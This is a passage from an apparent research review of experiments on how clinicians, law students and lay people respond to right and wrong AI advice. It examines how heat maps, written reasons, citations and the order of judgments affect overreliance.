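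Accuracy also doesn't capture a kind of overreliance that is common in open-ended tasks. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for eczema, then switches to pityriasis rosea because the AI suggests it. She has accepted a wrong answer, but her accuracy is zero before and after. Measuring the error-catching rate would have required counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, but the researchers report changes in accuracy instead.

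Doctors in another study also scored low. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, gave hundreds of doctors a similar task. Primary care physicians' first diagnosis was right for 14% of images, and dermatologists' for 27%. Even specialists find it hard to diagnose a rash from one photograph, without touching the skin or asking how long the patient has had it.

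Lay people's accuracy had further to fall because their question was easier. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those without AI help, who could search the web, were right 7.9% of the time. Wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much either, whatever their training.

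### What the medical students add

The students and physicians saw the same photographs and answered the same open question, so differences between the two groups can't be due to the task. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease.

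This measure counts ignorance as deference. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time without AI has a 78% chance of missing two cases out of two and a 69% chance of missing three out of three, so she could count as deferential without ever having followed the AI. If students were right 8% of the time on their own, their chances would be 85% and 78%. That gap of six to nine points is about as large as the one the researchers found, but it would arise even if both groups followed advice equally readily. Adjusting for self-rated knowledge removes only part of this problem.

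The same flaw affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people). People who are worse at the task are less likely to catch the AI's two mistakes on their own, so the definition of deference partly guarantees this result. Xu and colleagues may still be right that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, but showing this would require counting how often people changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

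Factors other than medical training may also matter. Physicians and students who did better on three short puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer were less often deferential (*p* < 0.001), a clearer relationship than the one with being a physician (*p* = 0.037). The analysis also includes an estimate for physicians under 18, so at least one participant probably filled in the form carelessly or was not a physician.

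### Experience when there is more to lose

Experiments on medical scans avoid the floor effect because readers start with much higher accuracy. The wrong advice in them came without written reasons, so they test whether experience protects people from an AI's mistakes in general. Sánchez describes one on mammograms, in which very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Part of each drop reflects the help that right suggestions gave, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

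Experts did better in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels), and the AI sometimes marked a vessel that had none. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable. With the false marks, that fell to 7. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, although their count could have fallen as far as the inexperienced readers' did. The figures imply only three people at each level.

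*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a gap in the same direction among people who take and read X-rays. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

Experience therefore seems to reduce the harm from wrong advice, but how much varies greatly by task, probably depending on whether the expert can see the answer for herself. A specialist who has looked at thousands of brain vessels can dismiss a false mark at a glance, whereas a family doctor with one photograph of an unfamiliar rash has much less basis for questioning the AI's opinion. Familiarity with the particular problem may help more than general medical knowledge.

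### Who judges first

Xu and colleagues found that the order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, and chance could easily explain both differences.

The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI's answer came first. Among lay people it rose by an average of 8.4 points, though none of the increases was statistically clear. Among physicians the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that saw written explanations. After adjustment for differences between the participants, that rise was 12 points and also not statistically clear, with an interval from 4 points lower to 29 points higher (*p* = 0.15). A clear rise among physicians would seriously qualify the claim that they are resilient, since many systems show the AI's answer from the start.

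The researchers describe this result more strongly in some places than in others. The preprint's abstract says that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published article's abstract says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see. In the Columbia DBMI piece, Xu again uses stronger wording, describing "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw written explanations first. The published abstract's cautious wording fits the figures best.

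Better evidence about when to show the AI's findings comes from experts doing their usual work. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings, with its confidence in each, alongside the X-ray. The other group recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

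Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional findings, so they seem to have anchored on their own opinion instead of the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a second opinion from a colleague, and they rated the AI as less useful. Judging first did not take them longer overall.

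In signal detection terms, the order mainly changed how readily the radiologists agreed with the AI, with no sign that it made them better at telling right findings from wrong ones. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so agreeing with it more often should have improved their accuracy. Accuracy rose only slightly in the group that saw the AI's findings from the start, because some of the extra agreement was with its mistakes. The order made very little difference to how far radiologists followed the AI on abnormalities that threatened the animal's life.

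## Clinicians shown deliberately wrong advice with and without reasons

In several experiments with clinicians, researchers chose what wrong advice the AI gave, how often it appeared and which clinicians also saw reasons for it.

### Heat maps that gave the bias away

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients whose lungs were failing. Each included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways). They assessed two patients without AI, then six with scores from an AI that was deliberately biased for three of them. About half of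 the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

The biases were crude rules, set out in the trial registration that Syfrah reproduces. One version of the AI gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one bias, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model.

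Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgements were right. The table adds the changes that Jabbour and colleagues report to that baseline.

| | AI scores only | AI scores with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased AI (the table differs slightly because of rounding). The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may have recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss or none of it, but almost certainly not all of it.

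The averages cover clinicians' judgements of three diseases in each patient, so they understate the effect of the AI's bias on the one disease it concerned. If clinicians judged the other two as well as they did without AI, their accuracy on that disease must have fallen by about 34 points. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have.

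The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the X-rays. The highlighting covers the collar bones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density indicates the patient's age. The model had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented its output as a pneumonia score. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice.

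To benefit from the map, a clinician had to see that the colour lay on bone, know that colour marks what drove the score, and conclude that the score had no bearing on this patient's lungs. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Even then, the map did not rule out pneumonia, so the clinician still had to make the diagnosis from the symptoms, blood results and X-ray, perhaps with the high score still in mind. Fok and Weld had expected the same limitation with a scan highlighted outside the lung.

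The design may also have made the maps less likely to alarm clinicians. A map appeared only when the AI scored a disease above 50 out of 100, so clinicians always saw it beside a claim that the disease was likely. The participants were also not radiologists, who might have found the maps easier to interpret.

Heat maps have added little in other specialist work, even when the AI was not deliberately biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was small enough to be due to chance.

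### Reasons for the wrong antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested explanations that listed the facts an AI had weighed. They asked 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician made five choices alone and 12 with a recommendation from a simulated AI. Four of the 12 recommendations were wrong.

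A wrong recommendation was a drug that five experts had rated a poor choice for that patient, such as venlafaxine for someone with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It came with the same reassuring figures as a correct one, including a predicted 70–80% chance that the patient would still be taking the drug after three months.

Each recommendation came with either no reasons or one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a placebo, a sentence stating only that the AI used the patient's diagnostic codes. The second listed four aspects of the patient's history that contributed to the prediction. The third gave experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone who cannot sleep. Clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. They averaged 0.357 without AI.

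| Reasons shown | Score when the AI was right | Score when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The score fell clearly below the baseline only when wrong advice came with a feature list (*p* = 0.004). This does not show that feature lists did more harm than wrong advice alone, because chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between the two scores (0.262 and 0.298) when each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of support. The results do suggest that telling clinicians what the AI had weighed did not protect them.

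Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature lists may have done the most harm because they were simple, noting that "less information within an explanation is not always better". The rules of thumb contained more information, and clinicians who saw them scored highest when the advice was wrong. By a rough calculation, their lead over clinicians who saw feature lists falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. A plausible reason for the lead is that a rule about sedating drugs is a claim about treatment, which a psychiatrist can check against the patient and her own training. A feature list could accurately mention heart disease without explaining that it is a reason to avoid venlafaxine.

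The clinicians mostly did not follow the AI's advice. Correct advice did not clearly improve their choices, although the simulated AI would have scored 0.667 alone. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning picked the AI's drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Doctors disagree about antidepressants, so a score below 0.4 may partly reflect disagreement with the five experts, all of whom came from the north-eastern United States.

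### Written reasons compared with heat maps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written reasons with heat maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, each with a single finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia. They saw 20 suggestions alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The model made the errors itself, but the researchers chose cases so that 30% of its suggestions were wrong.

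The model was trained on hospital radiology reports, and its explanations described visible signs, with details such as location and size. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the suggestion was right. A description of a shadow at the base of the lungs can be accurate even if the shadow is not pneumonia.

Across all cases, no format made participants clearly more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with written reasons than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Wrong suggestions were most persuasive when the written reasons were comparatively accurate, with participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with written reasons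 than with heat maps, because they agreed with the AI anyway.

Participants seemed more willing to agree with the AI when it gave written reasons. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with written reasons and an average of 63.8% of the others. They also liked written reasons best and thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with prose, although both made the same number of mistakes.

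Prose combined with a heat map did best when a sound explanation accompanied a right suggestion or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with the suggestion alone. One possible reason is that the prose named a sign and the map showed where to look for it, which together came closer to a claim that a doctor could test.

This benefit remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other differences did not. A hospital also cannot arrange for the quality of explanations to match the correctness of the suggestions, because it would first need to know which suggestions were wrong. Mismatches were probably more common in the experiment than they would be in practice, since Kayser and colleagues deliberately spread the quality of the explanations evenly. Without that adjustment, the model tended to include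 less correct information when it was wrong.

Poor heat maps seem to have alerted participants to wrong advice here, unlike in the experiment with the biased AI. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less accurate heat maps as more useful. Seeing many maps in a row would have helped them learn what a good one looks like. The researchers also asked after every case how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, which probably made participants examine the explanations more closely than they would in a clinic.

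### Boxes, typical X-rays and quick agreement

An experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two ways an AI can explain its advice on an X-ray. A local explanation concerns the particular image, such as a box drawn around the abnormal area. A global explanation concerns how the system works in general, such as a typical X-ray of the suggested disease shown beside the patient's own. A panel of radiologists had written the advice for an earlier study, and the researchers attributed it to a fictional AI. Each physician looked at eight X-rays, then saw correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. The researchers chose the two at random, so the same X-ray came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others.

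| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. Case difficulty cannot account for this. One X-ray showed a dislocated joint at the collarbone. All 75 physicians who saw a box with the right advice diagnosed it correctly, compared with 3 of the 23 who saw a box with the wrong advice.

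The researchers also measured simple trust, or "reliance without verification", by dividing how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the advice by the time spent on it. Physicians agreed faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. This does not prove that they skipped checking, because a box shows where to look and could make checking faster. If it had, though, physicians should have caught more of the wrong advice, and they did not. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either format was better or worse than a diagnosis alone.

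### Opposite reactions behind one average

All these results are averages, but Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) followed individuals in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. At Oxford, they asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging by eye was new to them. The researchers did not plant errors, and the AI alone was off by an average of 9.4 days.

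The participants' own estimates were off by 23.5 days on average. The average error fell to 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimate. In a third round they also saw explanations, which used heat maps and boxes to match parts of the image to similar parts of training images from fetuses of known age. The average error then fell to 14.3 days, but this further drop could easily be due to chance.

Six of the ten people improved with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by 0.4, 1.2, 4.4 and 4.6 days. The two smallest losses mean little, and with so few people and only 65 images each, some of the spread is surely luck. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to improve more, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

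At least one of the four was harmed by trusting the AI too little. This participant's estimates fell within the AI's range 97% of the time before the explanations and 69% afterwards. The participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, and their estimates improved by 7.1 days. When an AI is this much more accurate than its users, an explanation that seems strange to them can make them less accurate even though it makes them more sceptical.

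### Facts about the model and facts about the patient

Most of these explanations described how the AI reached its diagnosis. Heat maps marked the parts of the image that influenced the model's output, feature lists named the inputs it used, and images from other patients showed cases it rated as similar. These explanations could be accurate even when the diagnosis was wrong. Someone checking an AI's route through a maze can see that it is wrong if it crosses a wall, but a clinician can't tell from a heat map that highlights the collar bone whether the patient has pneumonia.

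The written reasons that Kayser and colleagues tested are a partial exception, because they described signs, such as a shadow, that a doctor could look for. But several diseases can cause the same shadow, so a doctor who found it had confirmed the reason but not the diagnosis. A finding helps expose a wrong diagnosis only if it is less likely under that diagnosis than under the correct one.

Doctors may not turn to explanations when something seems wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a nurse. An AI recommended doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and some of its recommendations were unsafe. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation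 itself. The four explanations beside it received an average of 94 glances each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small experiment. The doctors' final noradrenaline doses were much further from the AI's when its advice was unsafe. Doctors know what a normal dose looks like, so they could have recognized the unsafe advice from the recommended dose alone.

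An explanation can instead prompt doctors to recheck the patient's own evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI answered each time, and the researchers had reversed six of its 24 answers. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to check and signs to look for, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card gave no confidence score, heat map or conclusion of its own.

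When the AI was wrong, people with access to the cards looked back and forth between its answer and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. Heat maps were supposed to encourage this behaviour. However, Han and colleagues mainly measured gaze, and someone can look at the right spot and still misread it. They also found that participants with the cards were less likely to adopt wrong answers without checking, but this finding was exploratory.

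*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes an experiment in which clinicians saw both right and wrong recommendations and were more accurate overall with explanations than without. But overall accuracy can rise without clinicians catching more errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

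### Simulated advice and newer models

Heat maps and feature lists come from an older generation of AI, and current systems can explain themselves in fluent, specific prose. This difference matters most for the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. If a newer model wrote that it suspected pneumonia because the patient was over 80, any doctor could object, whereas a heat map highlighting the spine has to be interpreted. But the written explanation would help only if it gave the model's actual reason, and a model with the same bias might instead describe a shadow on the lung. The results of Kayser and colleagues also depend on a small model whose prose was often inaccurate.

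The age of the technology matters much less in the experiments on antidepressants and on boxes on X-rays, because people, not a model, chose the wrong advice. Those experiments tested how clinicians react to a confident mistake from any system. So did the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, in which the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists in that experiment saw no reasons for the suggestions, so wrong advice can do great damage even without an explanation.

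Tests with language models have so far given similar results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and then its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of misleading answers, though the estimates are extremely imprecise. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

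*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians accepted the model's answer more often when it had a supporting citation, even if the answer was wrong. This is worrying because a citation should come closest to giving a doctor a fact to check. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the model's right one 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without. Those who started with the right answer resisted the model's wrong one only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without.

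The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have called it supportive because they already believed the answer. Even so, the result differs sharply from that of Kim and colleagues, who found that lay people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw links to sources. A passage from a medical paper can be genuine and relevant but not apply to the patient, so a physician who confirms only that the passage exists can miss the error.

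## Law students reviewing court files and legal complaints with AI help

In many legal tasks, the case file contains the evidence that settles the question. A clerk who needs to know when a debtor last made a payment has to find the right page of the debtor's account statement. A citation to that page should be safer to rely on than a doctor's citation to a medical paper, which describes patients other than the one being treated.

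### Verdicts tied to quotations from the file

When companies sue over unpaid debts in California, fewer than 9% of debtors respond. The court can then grant a default judgment, an uncontested ruling for the company, which may then be able to take money from the debtor's wages. Court staff first have to check that the file meets roughly a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, audited 100 default judgments that one California court had granted to companies that buy old debts. They found 37 with errors that the company should have corrected before judgment, four with inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and four that the court should have refused. The files average about 55 pages, and staff may have as little as four minutes for each.

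The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the file includes proof that the debtor agreed to the debt. For each part of a requirement, a program retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages. The program then searches for each one in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards anything it can't find. After this, the model writes its verdict, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open each citation to see the original page.

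This procedure makes it very hard for the model to invent a quotation, but it doesn't guarantee that the quotation supports the verdict or that the program retrieved the right pages. A reviewer can confirm that the file contains a contract by reading the quotation, but one who doubts a "Not Satisfied" may have to search all 55 pages, because no quotation can prove that a contract is missing.

Worledge and colleagues chose this design because Fok and Weld had argued that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. Worledge's team tested it on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each case. The team randomly assigned each student to work with or without the assistant. Both groups had the full files and a checklist of the requirements.

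Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 5.6% more accurate in relative terms, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. They saved 12.6 seconds per requirement, which implies about 36 seconds with the assistant and 49 without. Over seven requirements, that is a little over four minutes per case instead of nearly six. The students saved the most time, 30% to 33%, on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. They saved 19% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

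### Fewer valid requirements rejected

The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show how many mistakes of each kind the students made. Each group completed 217 reviews of seven requirements each, or 1,519 decisions. The counts reproduce the reported 4.9-point gain.

| Requirement | Defects in the files | Defects caught without / with assistant | Valid requirements rejected without / with assistant |
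|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 35 | 32 / 34 | 44 / 24 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 / 16 | 25 / 11 |
| Amounts match the original complaint | 19 | 11 / 18 | 14 / 20 |
| Balance owed | 17 | 14 / 13 | 27 / 10 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 5 / 5 | 25 / 13 |
| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 1 / 1 | 11 / 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | none to catch | 8 / 3 |
| Total | 105 | 81 / 87 | 154 / 85 |

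Students using the assistant made 75 fewer mistakes than those without it, and 69 of the 75 came from rejecting fewer valid requirements. They also caught 83% of the defects, compared with 77% for students working alone. A likely explanation is that students working alone often failed to find a piece of evidence and concluded that it was missing, a problem that a citation to the right page solves.

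Students with the assistant did catch clearly more defects when they had to compare the amounts in two documents (18 of 19, compared with 11 without it). Citations should also help most with a "Not Satisfied" verdict in these cases, because two quotations side by side can expose a mismatch. The paper attributes this improvement to fewer wrong rejections, but its tables show that students with the assistant rejected slightly more valid requests of this kind.

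Part of the gain in catching defects may have come from speed. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a slower student would miss any defects there.

The students' main problem also differed greatly from the court's. Working alone, the students wrongly rejected 11% of valid requirements. The court had rejected none of 100 randomly sampled requests over the requirements the researchers checked, although six had major defects. A tool that mostly prevents wrong rejections would do little for a court that rarely rejects anything. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students' readiness to reject and their generous time limit may have hidden a larger benefit in catching defects. That is plausible, but court staff used to granting requests might also ignore the assistant's warnings.

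### When the assistant was wrong

Worledge and colleagues don't report how often students accepted the assistant's wrong verdicts, but their comparison of the students with the assistant working alone gives some indication. By the same kind of calculation, the assistant alone was wrong in 114 of the 1,519 decisions, and the students who used it were wrong in 103.

The students made fewer mistakes than the assistant on four of the seven requirements, 16 fewer in total. They must therefore have corrected at least 16 of its 114 wrong verdicts, an error-catching rate of at least 14%. The true rate could be much higher, because the students may also have overruled correct verdicts. For example, if 60 of their 103 mistakes came from overruling correct verdicts, they accepted only 43 of the wrong ones and caught 62%. On the requirement that amounts match, they made 21 mistakes to the assistant's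 16, so they overruled at least five correct verdicts there.

Most of the improvement could have come from students simply agreeing with the AI. Students working alone made 178 mistakes, and those with AI help made 75 fewer. If the students with AI help had accepted every verdict without reading the quotations, they would have made 114 mistakes, which is 64 fewer than the students working alone. No group saw the verdicts without explanations and citations, so the experiment can't show how much the quotations contributed to accuracy or speed.

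Some of the answers counted as the assistant's mistakes may also have been reasonable readings of the file. The researchers treated the majority answer of three law student annotators as correct, and the annotators agreed on the date of the last payment only 85% of the time.

### A one-sentence summary or highlighting

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of added text and of pointers to the original separately. In the experiment, 206 students from nine American law schools received three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. They answered detailed questions about each, such as which state a company had an address in, and judged whether the plaintiff should win.

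The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four versions. One had no AI help. Another added a one-sentence summary, for example, that the defendant had wrongly tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff misleading information. A third shaded the words in the complaint that had most influenced the summary in blue, with darker shading for more influential words. The last had both the summary and the shading.

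Students without AI took an average of 22 minutes and 18 seconds. Those with only the highlighting took 15 minutes and 41 seconds, about 30% less. The summary alone saved no measurable time. Students with both finished faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone.

Accuracy was almost the same in all four groups, ranging from 85.4% with both kinds of help to 87.7% with the summary alone. The researchers' statistical test counts groups as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, about seven percentage points here. The highlighting could therefore have lowered students' accuracy by a few points, and the groups would still have counted as equivalent.

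Nielsen and colleagues conclude that too much AI help can reduce its benefits. The evidence is thin, because the time difference between highlighting alone and highlighting with a summary isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. The summaries were also terse and had little to do with most of the questions. For example, a sentence about misleading debt collection doesn't help a reader find a company's address. The experiment suggests that pointers into a document can be more useful than a description of it, but it doesn't test elaborate explanations.

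The researchers could not establish why the highlighting saved time. Students were no more likely to answer correctly when the answer was highlighted, which the researchers took as evidence against the highlighting having pointed students to the answers. But students had no time limit and could keep looking until they found the right passage, so the highlighting could have led them there sooner without raising accuracy.

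The experiment also couldn't test whether students catch AI mistakes, because the researchers used only summaries that two attorneys had judged ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints they started with, 58 had summaries that met this standard.

### Arguments for and against several laws

The clearest evidence on wrong legal advice comes from lay people. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* describes an experiment on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to let users report illegal posts. Users have to say why the post is illegal. The 450 participants lived in Germany, were recruited through Prolific, a paid-study website, and did not need legal training.

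Each participant reviewed 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose the provision of German law that each illegal post broke. One group worked without AI. Another saw one suggested provision, highlighted, with a short reason. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the AI's advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

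| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw arguments on both sides did 28 percentage points better. When it was right, they did 4.7 points worse, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.19). If both figures are accurate, the two-sided version would give more accurate reports overall unless the AI was right more than about 86% of the time.

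Arguments on both sides helped more with some AI mistakes than others. For a post that incited hatred, the AI might wrongly suggest the closely related law on inciting crime, the broader one on insulting religions, or an irrelevant one on forging data. The arguments helped most when the wrong law was closely related to the right one. When it was irrelevant, the estimates from the statistical model imply no advantage, probably because most people can see without counterarguments that a racist post isn't data forgery. The paper nevertheless describes an advantage for every kind of mistake.

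The counterarguments may not have caused the improvement. The two-sided version also removed the highlighted suggestion, so participants may have done better because they had to choose for themselves. The counterarguments were also often weak. The researchers gave the planted wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments and often gave the other incorrect provisions little more than placeholder text. Testing a version with both the arguments and a highlighted suggestion would separate the two effects. The lack of a recommended answer may also explain why these alternatives helped more than the ranked lists of diagnoses that Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists.

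Choosing the right law more often did not lead participants to write better reports. Two trained raters scored the reasons participants gave for each report, and the scores were about the same with either kind of AI help or none. Participants also chose what should happen to the post. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments on both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the counterarguments led people to choose less severe actions.

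### Letting AI revise a finished memo

Lawyers also use AI to rewrite their own work, where an AI mistake may be a changed word in an otherwise good paragraph. University of Minnesota law professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz studied this in a trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with about 100 upper-level law students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* summarises the results.

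The students worked through four tasks about an unfamiliar area of property law, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* (2026) describes in detail:

1. They had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo setting out the rule. Half the students used AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo, applying the rule to a client's problem. Nobody used AI, but students could consult their first memo.
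4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone used AI.

Students who used AI on the first memo produced work that was 50% to 70% better. They also did better on the second memo, which they wrote without access to the AI, although the researchers had expected early AI use to leave them with a poorer grasp of the law. Their advantage on the second memo disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first.

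Schwarcz said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had helped students understand the rules, and that this understanding carried over. But the students still had their first memos, so those who had used AI may just have had better notes. The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding, and the researchers report that early AI use did not reduce comprehension.

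The instructions also encouraged careful use. Schwarcz explained that students had to upload the sources, ask the AI for the rule, read the sources themselves to check its answer, and ask about anything unclear. They could do this because the packet was short. One of the researchers, replying to comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), said it was 12 pages and under 5,000 words. Students without AI used 69 of their 75 minutes on average. A lawyer with thousands of pages to review could not check an AI's summary in the same way.

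In the revision stage, however, students with weak second memos often improved them with AI, while many with strong ones made them slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that the students were tired after nearly three hours, had little time, and deferred too much to the AI. He has noticed in his own work that AI can subtly make wording less precise, and that writers may miss the change because they already know what they meant. He calls this explanation speculation.

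This fits the idea that people check less closely when checking takes more effort. A reader can check a quotation from a court file against one passage, but a rewritten memo may contain a change in any sentence. To catch a harmful change, the student has to compare the two versions and work out whether each new phrase still states the law correctly, and twenty minutes leaves little time for that.

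The evidence that AI harmed the strong memos is weaker than it sounds, because no group revised without AI. Students with unusually high marks have often had some luck, such as a generous grader, and tend to score lower next time, while those with unusually low marks tend to score higher. This effect, called regression to the mean, could produce part of the pattern even if the AI's revisions made no difference. Comparing these results with those of a group that spent the same 20 minutes revising without AI would show how much of the pattern it explains.

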